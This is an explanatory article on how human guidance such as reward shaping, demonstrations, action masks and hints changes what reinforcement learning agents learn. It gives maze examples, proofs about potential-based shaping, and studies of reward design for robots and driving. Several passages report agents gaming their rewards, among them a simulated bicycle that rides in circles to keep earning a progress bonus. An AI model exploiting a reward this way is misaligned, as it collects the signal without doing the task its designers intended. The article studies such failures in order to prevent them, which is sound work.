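# How human guidance changes what reinforcement learning agents learn

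## What counts as guidance, and what it can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Nobody tells the program which action is right in a given situation. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve how language models (the systems behind chatbots) work through math and programming problems.

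*Guidance* here means anything people add to training beyond the task and its final reward, such as points for partial progress, examples of good play, limits on which actions the agent can take, or a hint beside the problem. People rarely train an agent without any. Two systems can reach the same score with very different amounts of guidance, and one of them may fail as soon as it is removed.

### The learner and its reward

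A small maze can introduce the vocabulary. A robot has to reach an exit four squares due north of its start, but a wall blocks the direct path. Going through a passage to the east takes six moves (one east, four north, one west), and going through a passage to the west takes ten (three west, four north, three east).

The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is the square it occupies, and its *actions* are moves in the four directions. It receives a *reward* of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. One complete attempt under the current policy is a *rollout*, or an episode.

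Training aims to raise the *return*, the total reward of an episode with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the six-move route earns 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and the ten-move route earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39. With γ = 1, both would earn 1, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

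A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. On the short route, the last square before the exit has a value of 1, the square before that 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. In some learning methods, the agent estimates these values and chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest one. Others, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. With either kind of method, the agent must sometimes *explore*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise it would never find out which of them are better.

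Most guidance is meant to shorten exploration, which is slow when rewards are rare. A robot that picks directions at random has 1 chance in 4,096 of walking the short route without a false move, and about 1 in a million for the long one. In a maze this small, it will eventually find the exit anyway. But every extra move on the route divides the chance by four, and until the first success all returns are zero, so they don't distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. In the simplest value-based methods, only the square next to the exit gains any value from the first success, and later episodes have to carry that value backwards one square at a time.

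### The same scheme for language models

The same terms apply to language models. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is usually treated as an action, and the text so far as the state (*DéjàQ*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which the reward comes from an automatic check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and awards 1 or 0. The update then makes solutions that passed more likely and solutions that failed less likely (*ReSyn*, 2026). DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this kind of training, with sixteen attempts per question, raised a model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

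Rare rewards cause the same trouble here as in the maze. The most common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, every attempt will fail in about 85% of groups of sixteen. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this lack of signal as a weakness of GRPO, along with its giving every step of a solution the same credit, whether the step was the key insight or a detour.

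### Where guidance enters

Researchers use the word "guidance" loosely. In a survey of the field, *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) find meanings that range from all interactive teaching to suggesting a few actions to choose from. They sort advice by the part of the algorithm it affects: the reward function, the value function, the policy, or the decision at the moment of acting. For someone designing a training run, it is more practical to sort guidance by which of four things they have to change.

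Guidance can change the reward. A designer can add points for intermediate steps, much as a parent might pay a child a little for each day of piano practice, and not only for a good recital.

Another is what the agent starts with before it receives any reward, which includes its initial weights (the numbers inside the network) and any human data that shaped them. An agent shaped by human data is like an apprentice cook who has watched a chef for a year and already has some idea how long to boil an egg.

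The designer can also limit what the agent may do or observe, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a child's ball out of the gutter but leave the child to throw it.

Finally, guidance can change the text of the problem, which matters mostly for language models. A textbook hint such as "try substituting u = x²" makes an exercise much easier without changing the student, the marking scheme or the permitted methods.

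Real systems mix these, including some that sound unguided. DeepSeek describes its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the product of "pure reinforcement learning", in the sense that the company gave it no worked examples of reasoning before the reward-based training, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. Yet guidance entered at all four places. The starting weights came from a large language model that DeepSeek had already trained. Part of the reward was for putting the reasoning between designated markers. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the cap late in training, both accuracy and the length of responses jumped. It also wrapped every question in a template with instructions to reason first and answer afterwards.

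### What guidance can change

Guidance may change how fast an agent finds a strategy, which strategy it finds, or whether it keeps that strategy after the guidance ends. A single intervention can do all three, as an experiment on a simple strategy game shows.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a game with maps of four sizes. Most possible commands in this game are invalid because they address a square that holds none of the agent's units. On the largest map, a randomly chosen square holds a usable unit about once in 300 tries. Some agents trained with a *mask*, which reduces the probability of choosing invalid squares to nearly zero. Others could choose any square, and in most of these runs they lost points for invalid commands.

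On the smallest map, the mask mainly sped up learning. Masked agents reached the full return of 40 after about 9% of the training steps, and agents with a well-chosen penalty reached it after about 14%. On the three larger maps, masked agents still scored 40, while no penalty setting averaged more than 1. This larger gap may be the same effect on a harder problem, because training budgets are finite and, in practice, an agent won't find a strategy that would take a hundred times longer to find.

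Then Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from the trained agents. The returns fell from 40 to 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4, in order of map size. The agents' performance had depended partly on the mask, but they had also learned some skill of their own, since even a return of 17 is far higher than the penalty-trained agents achieved on the same maps.

The drop occurs because an agent that never has the chance to choose an invalid action gets no signal about which actions are invalid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained the network to predict validity alongside its main task, then used those predictions in place of the true mask. Performance was 43.2 with the predictions and 43.9 with the true mask. Using guidance therefore doesn't have to make an agent dependent on it, but someone has to notice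 the dependence and train against it.

Another remedy is to withdraw the help gradually. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed two solved examples before each training problem with a probability that started at one half and fell steadily to zero. They withheld the examples at random from the beginning because a model that always saw them might come to rely on them. On a word-sorting task, a small language model trained this way solved 76% of new problems without seeing examples, compared with 53% after ordinary training. With a different training algorithm, however, the same method cut success on a matrix-manipulation task from 8.7% to 1.7%.

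The test on Q, a terse programming language used in finance, looks more like a change of strategy. After ordinary training, the model had mostly learned to write code that runs. Of its programs, 89% were valid Q but only 5% solved the problem. With the fading examples, 81% were valid and 26% solved the problem.

Sometimes a designer changes the agent's strategy on purpose and accepts worse performance. When training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly.

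### Four amounts of help in one maze

In the maze example, suppose the designer knows the exit is to the north and has walked the western passage but not the eastern one.

The mildest form of guidance is a shaped reward, such as a bonus of 0.1 for every move north and a penalty of 0.1 for every move south. The first bonus is now two correct moves away (east, then north), which a random policy makes once in sixteen tries. The agent can still take either route, and the shorter one still earns more. Some bonuses change which policy is best, but one way of computing them, from a number assigned to each state, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

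A demonstration has more influence on what the robot learns. The designer steers the robot once along the western passage and trains the policy to copy that route before reward-based learning begins. The robot now reaches the exit on its first attempt, for a return of 0.39. It can still improve on this, but only if it steps east by chance and then makes five more correct moves on squares the demonstration never covered, so it may well keep the ten-move route permanently.

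Next, the designer decides that the eastern passage is a dead end and blocks the move east from the starting square. Exploration gets easier because the agent has fewer moves to try, but it can no longer learn the six-move route, however long it trains. If someone later removes the block, the agent will have learned nothing about what lies to the east.

The most detailed guidance is a full list of moves, such as three west, four north, three east. If the robot just executes the list, it succeeds immediately and has nothing left to learn.

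The designer settles a larger share of the final route in advance with each step along this series. The demonstration gives the agent more information than the block does, but information is a different measure. Najar and Chetouani use a related scale, which runs from autonomous learning through feedback, guidance and instructions to demonstration. They put demonstration at the top because in much of robotics the teacher physically controls the machine throughout. A demonstration that only sets the starting weights is weaker, since rewards can still move the policy away from it. Najar and Chetouani also count a step-by-step plan of action as a form of advice, and note that in theory it hardly differs from a demonstration.

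### Hard-coding and memorisation

The natural objection that a robot with a list of moves has not learned anything combines two complaints, and one can be valid without the other.

*Hard-coding* means that the designer sets the behaviour with a rule, so training could not have produced anything else. *Memorisation* means that the agent reproduces stored answers or sequences of actions that fail when the situation changes. The first is a criticism of where the behaviour came from, and the second is a criticism of how widely it works.

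Suppose the designer hard-codes a single rule into the robot: keep your right hand on the wall and walk. The robot learns nothing, but the rule gets it out of this maze and any other maze with an exit in its outer wall and no free-standing walls inside, including mazes drawn after the designer wrote the rule.

A robot trained without guidance, using only the reward at the exit, can memorise a route. After enough episodes, it settles on going east once, north four times, then west, a route the designer did not know existed. If someone then closes the eastern passage, the robot repeatedly walks into the new wall, because its policy ties a direction to each square and takes no account of where the walls are.

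The list of moves fails both because the designer, rather than the agent, worked it out and because it works in only one maze. A policy trained on thousands of different mazes, with the walls visible to the agent, may avoid both problems. Hard-coding also comes in degrees. The block on the eastern passage hard-codes one decision and leaves the rest to training. The mask in Huang and Ontañón's game does the same, since the agents learned to harvest but did not learn which squares they could command.

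The wall-follower and the unguided robot both reach the exit of the original maze every time, so the difference between them shows only when somebody moves a wall.

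## Adding rewards for intermediate progress

The small bonus for each move north in the maze is an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the final result. But the agent may find a way to collect the intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling over was enough to teach the agent to balance. Randløv explains in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998), that the agent chose at each moment how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres.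 On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

A rider who keeps falling is penalised often, so there is plenty to learn from. A distant goal provides no such feedback, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it but did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their description of how the agent then rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The bicycle earned the bonus on the side of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the side where it rode away, so circling kept earning reward.

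### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

The same failure can occur with only three states: A, B and the goal. From A, the agent can only go to B. From B, it can go to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, or back to A, which gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal from A is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth 0.

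If the agent also gets a bonus of 1 for every step forward, finishing earns 1 on the first move and 3 + 1 on the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Looping earns 1 on every other move forever, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Because looping earns more, an agent that learns to maximize its discounted reward will loop and never reach the goal.

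Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent generally receives a reward for moving to a more promising state and a penalty for moving back. In the bicycle example, it would have been penalized on the half of the circle that led away from the goal.

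In the three-state example, let Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, moving back gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, and moving from B to the goal gives 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Starting from A, the discounted return for going to B and then the goal is 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. Going to B and back once returns 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, and repeating that loop forever returns −0.19/(1 − 0.9²) = −1.0.

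| Reward | Finishing | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step forward | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 1.7 | −1.0 |

Both values in the last row are exactly 1 lower than in the first row, and 1 is the potential of A, where the agent started. To see why this always happens, add up the shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

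(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so do the two terms for s₂ and for every later state except the last. After N moves, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) give this argument for tasks that never end in *Calculus on MDPs*. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, and the shaping adds up to −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays best, and any policy that was nearly the best stays nearly the best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

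When episodes end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and it depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can take one of two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent takes the exit with no original reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that don't end there.

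This is why the goal in the three-state example has a potential of 0, even though it is the most desirable state. The shaping reward for the final move is −2, which cancels the potential the agent accumulated on the way rather than punishing it for success.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, adding a potential-based bonus is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. For any other bonus, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. If the goal reward in the three-state example were 4, the bonus of 1 per forward step would do no harm, since finishing would be worth 5.5 and looping would still be worth 5.26. But the designer would have to know the goal reward and the length of the loop to be sure of that.

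Jenner and colleagues found that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition to the rewards even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as moving through a wall in a maze. To prove this, they assume that γ is below 1, that rewards are bounded and that the task goes on forever (an ending counts as a state the agent never leaves). They also assume that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent could have separate actions for reaching them.

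The maze bonus of 0.1 for a move north and −0.1 for a move south is nearly potential-based. With γ = 1, it is equivalent to a potential of −0.1 for every square the robot still has to go north. With γ = 0.9, a move north followed by a move south gives a net reward of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, and a robot that repeats this forever collects about 0.05 in total. The short route is worth at least 0.59, so the flaw does no harm in this maze.

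### The potential as a first guess

Many value-based methods keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state, and update one entry after every move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but starts with each state's potential added to that state's Q-values. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experience, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

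In the three-state example, suppose the first learner's table starts at zero and the second's starts at 1 for A and 2 for B. When the first learner moves from A to B, it receives a reward of 0.8. Its estimates for A and B are both 0, so its error is 0.8. The second learner receives no reward for the same move, but its discounted estimate for B is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and its old estimate for A is 1, so its error is also 0.8. After the update, the two tables still differ by the potential of each state, which is the same for all actions in that state. Almost all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so under those rules the two learners behave identically.

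Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. Experience gradually overrides this guess, so even a bad one does no permanent harm, though it can waste a lot of time. Wiewiora warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the agent needs only polynomial time in environments without randomness.

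The ideal guess would be the value of each state under the best policy. In the three-state example, these values are 2.7 for A and 3 for B. With these values as potentials, both correct moves give a reward of 0 and the move back to A gives −0.57, so the agent can recognise the mistake immediately. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value the *reward horizon*, which is one move in this example, and argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening it.

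The true values aren't known in advance, but a rough calculation may come close. Klassen describes one test by Ng and colleagues that used a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10. For a harder version, in which the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags it had already collected.

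Even a perfect potential can fail if the rest of the setup does not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents on a 25-by-25 grid the true optimal values as potentials. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, the agents converged fast but took much longer to become stable, and starting just 0.01 away from 0 removed that delay. With this potential, correct moves earn 0 and mistakes earn less. An agent whose estimates start at 1 finds every move worse than estimated, so it has to try them all. If its estimates start at −1, the first move it tries may look better than the untried ones even if it is a mistake, and the agent keeps choosing it.

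Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko asked whether the designer could adjust the potential to fit them. Scaling up the potential has limited use because the final move subtracts the full potential of the state before it. If that potential exceeds the goal reward, the total reward for reaching the goal is negative. With a potential of 5 at B, for example, entering the goal would give 3 − 5 = −2. The best policy would not change, but an agent whose estimates start at zero would initially learn to avoid the goal. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the potentials can usefully span a range of only 1.

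Adding a constant to all the potentials except those of terminal states works better. It shifts the reward for every ordinary move by the same amount, which the designer can choose to match the initial Q-values. However, it shifts the reward for moves that end the episode by far more (ten times as much with γ = 0.9), so the agent may become too eager or too reluctant to end episodes. Discounting also causes a problem when the potential varies smoothly. With γ = 0.9, an agent in a state with a potential of 2 has to increase it by more than 0.22 in one move to get a positive added reward, and a smaller increase brings a penalty.

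### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to put a number on a situation, so an obvious extension is to give a potential Φ(s, a) to each action a in each state s. The sum still cancels term by term, but it now leaves the potential of the first state and action, and the agent chooses that action. Each action's shaped value is its true value minus its potential, so the ranking of the actions can change.

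In the three-state example, finishing from B is truly worth 3, while going back to A and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. If going back has a potential of −1 and everything else has a potential of 0, going back appears to be worth 3.43, so an agent that compares shaped values will prefer it. To choose correctly, the agent has to add each action's potential back before comparing.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any advice, stated as a reward, into a potential that the agent learns during training. They argued that if this potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that this was a mistake. The agent has to add back the current potential, which stops being zero as soon as the agent learns anything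 from the advice.

They tested this on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, even when they explored much more, but agents that added back the current potential did. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. In this method, the potential of a recommended action keeps falling as the advice accumulates. The agent adds back the latest and lowest potential, although its earlier shaping rewards came from higher ones. This overcorrection discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

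Behboudian and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task and, separately, a value for following the advice. To choose an action, it adds the two, multiplying the advice value by a weight that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent uses only the task values. The fading examples that Agashe and colleagues gave to language models follow the same principle. With the bad adviser, Behboudian's agents still found the shortest path. With good advice, they learned faster than unadvised agents on a 20-by-20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

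The designer still has to decide how fast the advice should fade. Behboudian and colleagues set this speed according to the quality of the advice. On the two-by-two grid, the weight on the advice reached zero after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and after 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess, and if bad advice fades slowly, the agent has less training time left to recover from it.

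Many newer methods also revise the guidance while the agent learns. A potential that changes over time is safe in principle, as long as the value added when the agent enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves. Modern training can break this rule. For example, agents often learn from stored past experience, and an old move may carry a shaping reward from a potential that has since changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of such methods, from fixed schedules to rewards supplied by large pretrained models, and examines when the guarantees still hold under these practices. Researchers still don't know how fast the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

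### What shaping changes when the best policy stays the same

If shaping does not change which policy is best, it can only affect how the agent learns that policy. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed how much shaping can reduce the experience an agent needs. They started from a method that encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value and shrinking that bonus each time the action is tried. In their version, the designer also supplies a rough value for each state and a factor β, such that the true value is never more than β times the rough one. The algorithm uses the rough values to shrink the bonuses further and cap its value estimates.

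Most of the benefit comes from the ceiling. If it shows that an action cannot lead to anything as good as the best alternative, the agent stops choosing that action after a limited number of tries, and so stops visiting the states it could reach only that way. Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total return the agent loses during training compared with following the best policy from the start. In the usual bound, the main term grows with √(S × A × T), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. With shaping, S includes only the states that the rough values cannot rule out. The regret from ruling out the others grows only with the logarithm of T.

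How much this helps depends on the shape of the problem. In one of Gupta and colleagues' test mazes, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal on the left, and good shaping removes the right half from the search. In another, a single corridor leads from the start to the goal, so there is little to rule out, and the gain was much smaller. Moderate errors in the rough values (a β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but large errors slowed learning, especially in mazes where only a few paths lead to the goal. Gupta and colleagues made their rough values by distorting the true values, which a real designer would not know, so their results show only how much good guidance helps once someone has it.

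A method can also preserve the best policy and still leave the agent with a worse one when training stops. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, studied Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. One common choice is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but agents trained with it tend to seek out risky situations, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

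Forbes and colleagues tried several ways of making the bonus safe, including the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues and one that subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of an episode. None of them did better than the plain, unsafe bonus. Forbes and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuitable for long episodes that require a lot of exploration. They then developed a method that changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best, and this method did beat the plain bonus. Ideally, it would find those places using the true value of each action, but in the game the agent has only its own estimates.

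### Dense and sparse rewards on robot arms

Most rewards used in practice are not potential-based. Gupta and colleagues note that designers of large systems, including OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, have relied heavily on handcrafted rewards. Designers usually arrive at these by repeated adjustment and accept that the result may favour a somewhat different policy. In robotics, a typical example is a *dense* reward, which gives informative feedback at every step, such as a penalty equal to the distance from the target. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that, in tracking tasks, this kind of reward encourages the agent to be in a good state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for getting to a better one.

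*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a dense reward of this type with two sparse ones. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to a target, which was smaller in the hard version than in the easy one. At each step, the dense reward subtracted a penalty for the tip's distance from the target and added 1 if the tip was inside it. One sparse reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The other was −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped, so the agent could learn only from how long its episodes lasted.

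Thirty agents trained with each reward. Those with the dense reward learned fastest, and those with the constant −1 learned slowest and most erratically. After training, though, the agents with the constant −1 reached the target about three times as fast as the densely rewarded ones in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

Part of the gap could arise because only the constant −1 required the arm to slow down at the target, which the other agents had trouble doing. But Vasan and colleagues also scored all the agents by the dense reward. The two groups were about equal in the easy version, and the agents trained with the constant −1 scored higher in the hard version. No policy can outscore the best policy for the dense reward by this measure, so the densely rewarded agents must have fallen short of it. The dense reward must therefore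 have led them to a mediocre policy that further training did not improve enough.

Sparse rewards only work if the agent sometimes succeeds by accident. Vasan and colleagues concluded from their simulations that, as a rule of thumb, an untrained policy should reach the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. They then used the constant −1 reward to train four real robots from camera images, with five runs per robot. All four learned their tasks. Two robot arms and a wheeled robot needed a little over an hour of experience, and a small, slower mobile robot needed 4.4 hours, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, agents trained with the constant −1 reward stayed on target longer than agents trained with a dense reward but were only marginally faster, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

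These robots also had human help, though not through the reward. Vasan and colleagues decided how close to the target counted as success and how long each attempt could last before the robot started again from a new position. On one of the arms, the untrained policy reached the target about 13 times in 20,000 steps when attempts were limited to three or six seconds. With a 30-second limit, it reached the target about 8 times, which is below their threshold.

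## Tuning a reward function by trial and error

Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write one, train an agent with it, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and train again until they like the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

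Each adjustment can add the designer's ideas about how to do the task. Suppose a simulated car weaves between lanes, so the designer adds a penalty for changing lanes. The weaving stops, but the reward now discourages the car from changing lanes to avoid a swerving driver. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a lane-change penalty in published research, along with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and steering straight at all times.

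Trial and error also fits the reward to the conditions of the test runs, because the designer sees how one algorithm responds after a certain amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the test agents, with unknown effects. If someone later uses the same reward to compare two algorithms, the comparison favours the one used to tune it.

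### What experts get wrong

Booth and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent has 200 steps. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

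They trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. Then they changed the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was only 0.07 for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.11 for two learning rates. They also compared the rankings from four algorithms, using a smaller set of 107 reward functions. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth.

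Each ranking used only ten agents per reward, so chance alone would lower the agreement somewhat. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials. One reward led to a total score over training between 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

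One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is three steps from the water, the agent has a 73% chance (0.9³) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. If the food is nine steps away, the chance is 39% (0.9⁹), and the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and never eating.

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, the property that let the bicycle keep earning reward by riding in circles.

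To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents with every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), the participant had abandoned a reward that did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant's early reward scored 138,092, while the final one scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This is a loose test, since a reward can count as overfit because of its results with an algorithm the participant never used.

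Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that the designer can tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm. Potential-based shaping is one way to do this.

### Checking a reward on paper

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and concluded that at least 13 used shaped rewards. They examined ten papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and all eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They propose eight checks that let a designer find some flaws in a reward function without training an agent. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

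| Problem | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for staying in the middle of the lane |
| Wrong order of preference | A higher return for crashing than for staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | A higher return for driving than for staying parked, even with frequent crashes |
| Loopholes | Driving in circles to keep collecting a reward for progress |
| Missing outcomes | No term for passenger comfort |
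| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changing the weights until the trained car drives well |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor or of when an episode ends |

The check on risk compares three outcomes: arriving, crashing halfway and staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 50 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, without discounting, arriving is worth 10, crashing halfway is worth 5 − 50 = −45, and staying parked is worth 0. If the car arrives with probability p, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

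10p − 45(1 − p) = 0.

This gives p = 45/55, or about 0.82, which means 4.5 successful trips for every crash. The car covers 45 km on those trips and another 5 km before the crash, so the break-even point is one crash every 50 km. A car that crashes every 60 km would earn more by driving than by staying parked. If the penalty were only 4, crashing halfway would earn 1, so even a car that always crashed halfway would earn more than a parked one.

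Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the ten papers. In seven, a certain crash earned more than staying parked. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest reward would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

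Knox and colleagues argue against setting a mild penalty just because a harsh one might teach a beginner never to move. They say the definition of the task should not depend on how well the agent already drives, even though the most useful penalty for learning does. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

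No glaring loopholes were found in the driving papers' reward functions, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. A designer who watches test runs will notice a car driving in circles, but it is harder to notice that the reward function is too tolerant of crashes, because a car that crashes may not have learned to drive yet.

### Shaping compared with other kinds of help

In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues studied how 48 computer science students and three experts passed on what they knew to an agent. Besides shaping the reward, participants could use *state abstraction*, grouping situations so that the agent treats them as the same. They could also write a *similarity function*, which specifies how alike two situations are, so that experience in one partly updates the agent's estimates for the other.

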